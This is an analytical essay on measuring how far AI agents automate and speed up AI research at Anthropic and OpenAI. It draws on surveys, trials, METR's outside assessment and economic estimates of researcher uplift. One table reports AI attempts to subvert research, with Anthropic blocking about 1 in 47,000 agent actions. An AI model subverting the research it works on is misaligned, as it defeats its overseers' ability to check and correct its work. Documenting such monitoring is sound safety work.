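By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines that went into production. It may be an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line and other software generated some of the code not attributed to Claude.

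AI can write most of a team's code without supplying most of its value. One guess, from a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is that engineers become less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a week, each worth one unit to its research. Now its members write 50 lines and AI writes 200, or 80% of the total. If each of the AI's lines is worth a quarter of a unit, AI supplies half of the value, and the team's weekly code is worth no more than before.

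Some of Claude's work at Anthropic is extra work of this kind. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic cites this as work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so Claude didn't save the company four years of labor.

Counting lines of code can also understate what AI contributes. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a short text prompt and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days, but it would add very little to a count of lines of code.

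Anthropic puts this incident among its most open-ended tasks, which have no clear specification and where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded at 76% of such tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. A second Claude model judged the sessions, counting a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. A mistake that both the engineer and the judge missed would therefore count as a success. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month, but that alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 50 percentage points.

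Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026, though some disagree. Claude also reviews code now. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past changes and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

### Running experiments

In 2026, OpenAI published two studies of how its own researchers use agents, *Research acceleration* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. The "jagged frontier" refers to how much the agents' success depends on the task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18 agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only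 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

The 79% is hard to interpret without knowing how often something went wrong. If three-quarters of training runs had no problem, an agent that never reported one would be right 75% of the time. But other evidence also suggests that agents have taken over much of the work of keeping experiments running. OpenAI found that researchers were posting fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and knew of no other human-run channel that was receiving those requests instead. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

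Among OpenAI researchers who ran experiments, the average number per person reached a record in August 2026. Agents probably helped, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

Anthropic gives each new model the same small exercise in running experiments. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It edits the code, times a run and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

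Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how much the original code can be improved. Code that engineers have already spent years tuning would presumably gain far less. The comparison between the two models is sounder, since both started from the same code. But the models only had to improve a single number. Lambert, who doubts a fast takeoff, agrees that agents can already handle this kind of problem.

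### Designing a whole study

In April 2026, Anthropic published an AI safety project in which Claude agents both designed and ran the experiments. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day face a similar problem with AI more capable than they are.

The project measured the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The agents had to find a way to close as much of that gap as possible while training the strong model with only the weak supervisor's help. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97%. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model scored 80% after training on correct answers, the researchers would have brought the strong model to about 65% and the agents to about 79%.

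The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, so the result doesn't show that they were better researchers hour for hour. But they could work in parallel, and their computing power cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, so a company could afford to run many such projects.

The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This is a serious limitation because AI research usually aims to improve the largest models, though many ideas that people test on small models fail in the same way.

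### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic compared next steps suggested by its models with those of researchers at 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher was about to take a detour. Mythos beat the researcher 64% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did so 51% of the time, or in about 17 fewer cases. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, decided which suggestion was better.

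To check the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of these. If researchers take a wrong turn at one decision in four, a model with the success rates from the two tests would choose better than they do at about 31% of all decisions. It would reach 50% only if they went wrong at about two-thirds of their decisions. This estimate is crude because many real decisions fall between a detour and a strong move. It suggests Mythos was still some way from replacing a researcher's judgment, but could already be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can tell when to follow it.

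Choosing between whole projects seems to be harder still. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

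With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. Even the best model's score is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% wouldn't mean that a model prefers bad proposals. It is more telling that the newer models showed no improvement while scores on coding and mathematics tests were rising quickly.

Chan and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from an earlier experiment, in 2025, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. The results may differ because models can learn which ideas were better from many past benchmark results, but may have only expert opinion to learn from when judging safety proposals.

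The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November study also criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", or poor work that an AI produces in quantity. Poor analysis can do more harm than broken code, because people notice a crash at once but can spend weeks following a wrong conclusion.

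The same interviews contain the best evidence that AI has begun to contribute ideas. Of the ideas the study sampled, the researchers credited those behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Helped" could mean anything from proposing an insight to drawing the chart in which a person noticed it. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than AI.

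*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by Ho at Epoch AI, proposed a system for tracking the automation of AI research, modeled on O\*NET, a long-established classification of all kinds of work. It divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. OpenAI used the system to sort its agents' output and found that every category had grown between January and August 2026, especially technical help and monitoring. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the output.

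This measure probably understates AI's influence on decisions because OpenAI counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. A one-sentence recommendation may settle how a team spends the next month, but it contains far fewer tokens than a program thousands of lines long.

### Anthropic's figure of 26%

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led about 26% of all the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. For example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

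According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and leadership to full autonomy. The resulting index weights tasks by human working time, so a week-long task counts for more than a five-minute one.

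By this measure, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

The rise from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how quickly Claude's contribution grew, because a task counts as led by AI only once AI does most of it. Suppose Claude did 45% of every task in February and 55% in August. Its contribution would have grown by ten percentage points, but the share of tasks led by AI would have risen from zero to 100%.

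The ratings may also be too generous, since Claude models produced them. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access to internal data so they can monitor figures like these. Until they report, outsiders have to trust the company's method.

A commenter on the Redwood Research blog argued that any figure for AI's share of the work has a more basic problem, because having AI changes what work a company does. Anthropic's tasks came from July 2026, when its staff were already using Claude for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. If Claude leads a thousand small repairs that nobody would have made by hand, its share of the work rises even though people have not handed over any of theirs.

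These problems make the exact figure doubtful, but the direction of change is much less so. Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks roughly tripled between November and May, as one would expect if people were starting to trust it with whole tasks.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's main figures are the rates at which agents finished delegated tasks without anyone stepping in, grouped by how long a person would have needed.

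| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These gains could come from better agents, better delegation, or both. If agents finish 80% of easy tasks and 4% of hard ones, and a quarter of delegated tasks are easy, their overall success rate would be 23%. If researchers then learned what agents are good at and raised the easy share to 55%, the same agents would succeed 46% of the time. OpenAI warns that its figures don't separate the two causes.

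The bias could also make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was. The September study found that researchers were giving them longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. OpenAI could settle the question by giving its March and October agents the same set of old tasks.

The 46% is also a share of the tasks that researchers delegate, not of all research. If researchers delegate half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents finish 46% of those alone, then agents finish only 23% of all such tasks alone. An agent that needs one hint may still save a researcher most of an afternoon. In the six months before the September study, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

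OpenAI defines its "automated research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September, the company said it had reached this goal. In October, when humans did not intervene, its agents were still failing at about two-thirds of tasks of four to eight hours. This failure rate is consistent with the company's claim because its definition allows for human help.

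Spending has grown even faster than success. OpenAI values its agents' work at the list prices it charges customers.

| Agent use at OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day | over $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile, per day | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

An agent workday is eight hours of running time. The agents' running time less than doubled while median spending roughly quadrupled, so each hour of agent work seems to have become more expensive. OpenAI says the increase in spending may partly reflect a shift to more expensive models and changes in how its agents work. Neither figure measures results, because both rise even when an agent spends all night on a hopeless approach or four agents repeat one another's work.

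Asked what they would give up to keep their agents, researchers in the study gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. This suggests that they find the agents' work valuable despite the complaints about slop.

The outputs OpenAI tracks include lines of code, experiments, and its own version of the ECI. The index is the most useful of the three for judging whether this activity leads to better models, but it can't show how much of an improvement came from agents rather than from people or additional chips.

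### What the companies leave out

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its consequences. Some involve testing AI systems, and others use staff surveys, records of day-to-day research, or company data on spending and staffing. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published versions of several of these metrics.

| Proposed metric | What it could show | Published by November 2026 |
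|---|---|---|
| Tests of research skill | Whether AI could do the work | Anthropic's code-speed and next-step tests |
| Staff surveys | Where researchers find AI useful | Both companies |
| Researchers' time | Whether people now direct AI instead of doing the work themselves | OpenAI, by area of research |
| Use of computing power | Whether agents take a growing share | Anthropic, for one week in July, comparing AI development with safety research |
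| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Whether AI is replacing labor | OpenAI, as agent use compared with labor costs |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight AI needs | Anthropic, in part: it blocked about 1 in 47,000 agent actions in August |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI helps to set direction | Not in these reports |
| Number of researchers | Whether companies need fewer people | Not in these reports |
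| What AI may do without approval | How much authority AI has | Not in these reports |

The most important gap is AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as which teams get computing power and when to start a large training run. OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue, but it gives no measurement. Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey each time a company makes such a decision, asking whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They expect companies to treat the answers as highly sensitive because they would reveal strategy. Researchers might also play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

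Several of the other metrics are ambiguous. Computing can take up more of a research budget because AI is replacing people or because chips have become more expensive. The number of researchers may even rise as automation advances, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable until AI can do that too. Chan and colleagues also worry that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention. But a company selling shares has a reason to overstate it.

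Even perfectly accurate figures could mislead someone trying to date a takeoff. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI did everything except set the direction of research, and then learned to do that too, progress might speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgment, each researcher can now steer much more work, which implies "compounding acceleration". But the gain compounds only if each new model lets researchers delegate more than the last one did, and a person can steer only a limited amount of work.

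Anthropic's staff already can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and they have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. As AI generates more ideas, a laboratory depends more on choosing well among them, the task on which models did worst.

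## How much faster AI makes researchers

AI can do most of a laboratory's coding without speeding up its research much, so people have also tried to measure the speedup directly. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, explains the idea as a choice in Redwood Research's April 2026 post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A company can either keep its AI or give it up and have every employee work X times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. The uplift is the value of X at which the company would find the two options equally good.

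Greenblatt thinks that making everyone X times as fast is much more useful than having X times as many people, because some work has to be done in order. For example, an engineer looking for a fault may have to run ten tests, each of which depends on the result of the one before. An engineer working four times as fast would finish in a quarter of the time, but four engineers would hardly finish sooner than one.

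### Which tasks to count

AI also changes what people choose to work on. METR (2026) illustrates this with a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and making changes to code. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| | Documents | Code changes | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
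| Typical day before AI | 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Typical day with AI | 4 | 4 | 24 | 8 |

With AI, the engineer does the old day's work in 4.8 hours instead of 8 (1.67 times as fast) and the new day's work in 8 hours instead of 24 (3 times as fast). METR assumes that a day's value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes. On that assumption, the new day is worth 2.24 times as much as the old one, and this ratio is the researcher uplift.

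The speedup figure for old tasks is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI has made quick. The figure for new tasks is too high because it values every code change at the five hours it would have taken without AI, and the engineer wasn't willing to spend that long on so many changes. The true speedup lies between the two as long as people divide their time sensibly.

Measuring the time saved on tasks can greatly exaggerate the benefit of AI. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it much faster. One of them now uses Claude Code to build personal apps that would each once have taken months. He built almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him. Counting the months saved would therefore overstate his gain, and in their model this error has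 no upper limit.

Records of AI use are also biased because they leave out the hours when people don't use AI. Suppose a researcher uses AI for one hour of an eight-hour day, on tasks that would otherwise take ten hours. The whole day's work would take 17 hours without AI, so the researcher works about 2.1 times as fast over the day. The gain in value is smaller if some of those tasks are Cadillac tasks. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives both reasons for doubting that a tenfold time saving means ten times as much value.

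### What staff say

Most published figures for uplift inside AI companies come from asking staff. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for its *Claude at Work Survey*. The possible answers included getting 0–20% more done "in the same time", which would count any extra work, however little it was worth.

In February 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated gains of 30% to 700% from Claude Opus 4.6, with a median of 100% (a twofold uplift) and a mean of 152%, according to the company's documentation as quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026). Because only 16 people took part, a single answer could change the mean a lot. Without the 700% estimate, it would have been about 115%.

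In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. That condition should exclude most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic still thought the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents might not have considered the question carefully. The apparent doubling since February is also hard to interpret, since both the model and the sample had changed. (A later self-report at Anthropic reached about 12-fold.)

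METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, and asked separately how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The questions about value included how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of them, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. Anthropic's fourfold figure looks more like an estimate of speed than of value.

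Even the value figures may be too high. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could look up published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about earlier research on such errors, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

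### The trial in which developers misjudged their speed

The main reason to distrust self-reports is a trial METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval was 2% to 39%, so a slowdown was likely but its size was uncertain. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

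Those models are long out of date, so the result is almost no evidence of how useful AI is now, but it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. The developers thought they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed when they were working at about 0.84 times, an overestimate by a factor of roughly 1.4. The same error would reduce Anthropic's figure of 4 to about 2.8. There is no particular reason to expect the same error, though, since inexperience with AI explained part of the developers' mistake.

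METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero effect.

By then, the method was becoming unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put some off. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had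 taken.

The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that stood to gain most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, tested part of this explanation with the published data. The speed-up was 6% across all tasks but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, so leaving out such tasks would lower the average. But 12% is still far from a doubling, and the trial can't show how much larger the gains were on work that nobody submitted.

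METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially and that this kind of trial is now unreliable. One alternative is to let each developer use AI for every task or for none. This stops developers from picking tasks, but even more of them may refuse to join. METR could also set the tasks itself, but then it would no longer observe the work that developers choose to do.

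### METR's criticism of Anthropic's February survey

Anthropic also used its 16-person survey to judge whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous. Its February 2026 risk report argued that the model couldn't automate research. The main evidence was that none of the 16 thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with this survey evidence. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", so someone who saw a 45% chance gave the same answer as someone who saw none. Five people initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. This may have pressured them to lower their estimates, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered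 the question, and according to METR, Anthropic's original report counted this as a no. Anthropic also told staff that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and one of its headings referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

Most of these flaws would make the model look less capable, but the 2025 trial suggests that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The same 16 people may therefore have overestimated their own uplift and underestimated the model's chance of replacing a colleague.

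METR agreed that the danger from Opus 4.6 was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use. It also pointed out that a model that can't fully automate research could still speed it up a lot.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic didn't ask follow-up questions this time, but suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers.

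### Greenblatt's lower estimate

Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Mythos had given Anthropic a true uplift of 4x. He guessed about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, compared with about 1.3x for Opus 4.5. The figure of about 1.6x that Todd attributes to him presumably comes from this guess.

Part of the argument was over what Anthropic's figure meant. The company had published almost nothing about this when it released Mythos, though it added details with its next model. "Four times as productive" could mean that people's current tasks would take them four times as long without AI, which is the measure that Cadillac tasks inflate most. Anthropic also said that uplift would have to rise about tenfold before AI doubled the company's overall rate of progress. If the current uplift was 4, it would have to reach about 40. Greenblatt thought an uplift of about 5 would be enough,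 so the 4 in the poll probably measured something different from his 5.

Greenblatt also believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4. This is his impression of other people's views, and he called his own estimate low in confidence and precision, so it is too weak to set aside the poll. He said that if he came to believe in fourfold uplift, his median estimate of the time until an "Automated Coder", a milestone in the automation of AI research, would fall from four years to about 1.3, mainly because AI would be further along than he had realized.

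One commenter suggested how people could honestly estimate a speedup as high as 4x. Soon after getting a new model, they remember the tasks that used to fill their days and now take minutes, but they haven't yet noticed which other tasks now slow them down.

### Working backwards from lines of code

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate uplift without asking anyone how productive they felt. Kwa started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per contributor and asked how much more research it implied, using a standard economic formula (a Cobb-Douglas production function) for output that needs two ingredients:

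research = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumed that β was one half and that AI helped only with coding. The amount of other work then stays the same, and uplift is 8^β = √8 ≈ 2.8.

However, code may be a poor substitute for thinking. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one can replace the other. It is 1 in the formula above, lower if research needs the two in fairly fixed proportions, and higher if more code can make up for less thinking. Kwa repeated the calculation for a range of σ values, each time finding what would have to be true for the amount of code to rise eightfold.

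| σ | Code per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers spend the time they save on that other work. To produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to make them extremely fast at coding, which would also free a lot of time for thinking. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller gain per hour is enough to produce eight times as much. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases.

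This is partly a coincidence. For σ close to 1, the change in the estimate is proportional to

(ln M)² / 2 − ln M

where M is the increase in code and ln is the natural logarithm. The expression is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to eight. If code had risen thirtyfold, the choice of σ would have mattered a great deal.

The result depends much more on β, which Kwa set at roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The basic formula gives an uplift of 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4, the same as the March poll, if they spent two-thirds. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before they had AI.

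Kwa also considered that AI might help less with important code, such as code for a large experiment, than with routine scripts. Under plausible assumptions, this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

### Three ways the estimate could be too high

AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person by a middle value of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise, and the version of the estimate that separates important code from routine code then gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains more than about half of the eightfold rise. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of it. It reached 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, though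 the newer models don't seem to write much longer code than the older ones.

Much of the extra code may also be barely useful. People at METR have used AI to diagram how all of a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check. The formula counts each additional line for less than the one before, but this may not correct for the problem enough. Kwa argues that such code must have some value. If people choose to spend an hour on it, and AI makes them at most 25 times as fast, each line should be worth at least a twenty-fifth of a line they would have written by hand.

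That argument assumes people spend their time where it helps research most. They may instead write code because working with an agent is fun or because colleagues admire high output. Kwa thinks this problem probably grows as AI gets better, whereas wordiness should inflate the count by a roughly constant factor.

None of the three has to be extreme if they occur together. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains after adjusting for that has almost no value, an eightfold increase in code becomes a 2.7-fold increase. The basic formula then gives an uplift of 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess. But Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code is surely too pessimistic. If AI also makes people 1.3 times as fast at everything else, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

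An uplift between 1.5 and 3 fits this evidence better than an uplift of 4. Kwa's method makes the upper half of that range more plausible than it looked in April, but a better estimate would require checking how much of Anthropic's new code its research needs.

### Better models or faster progress

Even a correct figure for uplift might not show that AI is speeding up its own development. One reader of Anthropic's report noticed that its charts jump when Mythos arrives, and suggested that they mainly measure each model's capability. A better model lets engineers write more code and succeed at more tasks, whatever made the model better. If Mythos was better mainly because of a larger training run, which is one of Todd's explanations, the extra code may be a result of progress rather than a cause.

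Suppose a company buys enough chips each year to train a much larger model, and each model lets its engineers write three times as much code as the last. Code per engineer will rise ninefold in two years, even if none of the extra code improves the next model. This growth would look like a feedback loop, with AI speeding up its own development, but the company would be progressing only as fast as it could buy chips.

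According to this objection, models may not improve faster even if researchers have become more productive, because model progress also depends on computing power. Others replied that better code can make training more efficient and so reduce the need for chips, though a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit those savings.

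## What an outside team found at Anthropic

Finding out whether AI is speeding up its own development requires measuring how quickly a laboratory's models improve and then working out why. AI companies keep most of the data for both steps secret. Anthropic let METR see some of it between August and October 2026, and METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

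### Eleven weeks of access

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a fuller list of the data, including measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

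Scores kept climbing steeply in the unreleased models that came after Mythos. Without those scores, as Mowshowitz points out, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace of progress has otherwise stayed the same. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model, to about 1.9.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied heavily on data the company supplied.

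Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that the company had done so and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but its findings did depend on material Anthropic removed, including most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. The company described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A table in the report lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, though some of the missing items were hard to describe without revealing confidential information.

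Mowshowitz thinks that the public report contains only the argument Anthropic allowed METR to make, and that the full version contains a stronger one. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version. METR, however, writes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain. Publishing everything would let outsiders check METR's reasoning but might not settle the question.

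### How much faster the models improve

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The table gives METR's main estimates. For each one, the last column shows how many months Anthropic would have needed, at its earlier pace, to make the past year's progress.

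| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Months of earlier progress in the past 12 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times | 24 |
| Figures that would not surprise METR | 1.3 or 3 times | 16 or 36 |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
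| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 |

The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for METR's choice of how to analyze them. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the noise.

METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. In that case, 1.4 may be closer to the truth. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Their scores would then be a poor guide to real ability, and Anthropic's own trend would be the better measure.

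The public numbers would therefore support a speed-up well below 2x almost as easily as one of 2x. METR's overall judgment also draws on the evidence that Anthropic removed, and readers have to decide how much to trust the people who saw it. One reason to trust them is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration. He writes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5x or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

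METR's conclusion covers only "well-specified" tasks, roughly those with clear instructions and checkable answers. Lorica doubts that it applies to messier real-world work. The TASTE results suggest that a model could improve twice as fast at well-specified tasks without getting any better at judging research proposals. The conclusion also covers only one company, and Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in October.

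### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A company that triples its training compute every year should see steady progress from it, so compute explains a faster pace only if its growth speeds up. METR could check this against Anthropic's records.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so by simple division AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the result is about 1.3.

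The 80% applies to the present. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, but according to Cotra, it thinks AI is probably the main reason progress is *still* fast. This could happen if, for example, a new training method caused a burst of progress and AI then took over enough of the research to keep the pace from falling back.

Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't check the cause as easily as the pace, for which METR could at least publish index estimates and a range.

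METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed much of this analysis too. The finding is not a forecast of further acceleration, since gains could shrink gradually even without a bottleneck.

### Cotra's estimate of tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast.

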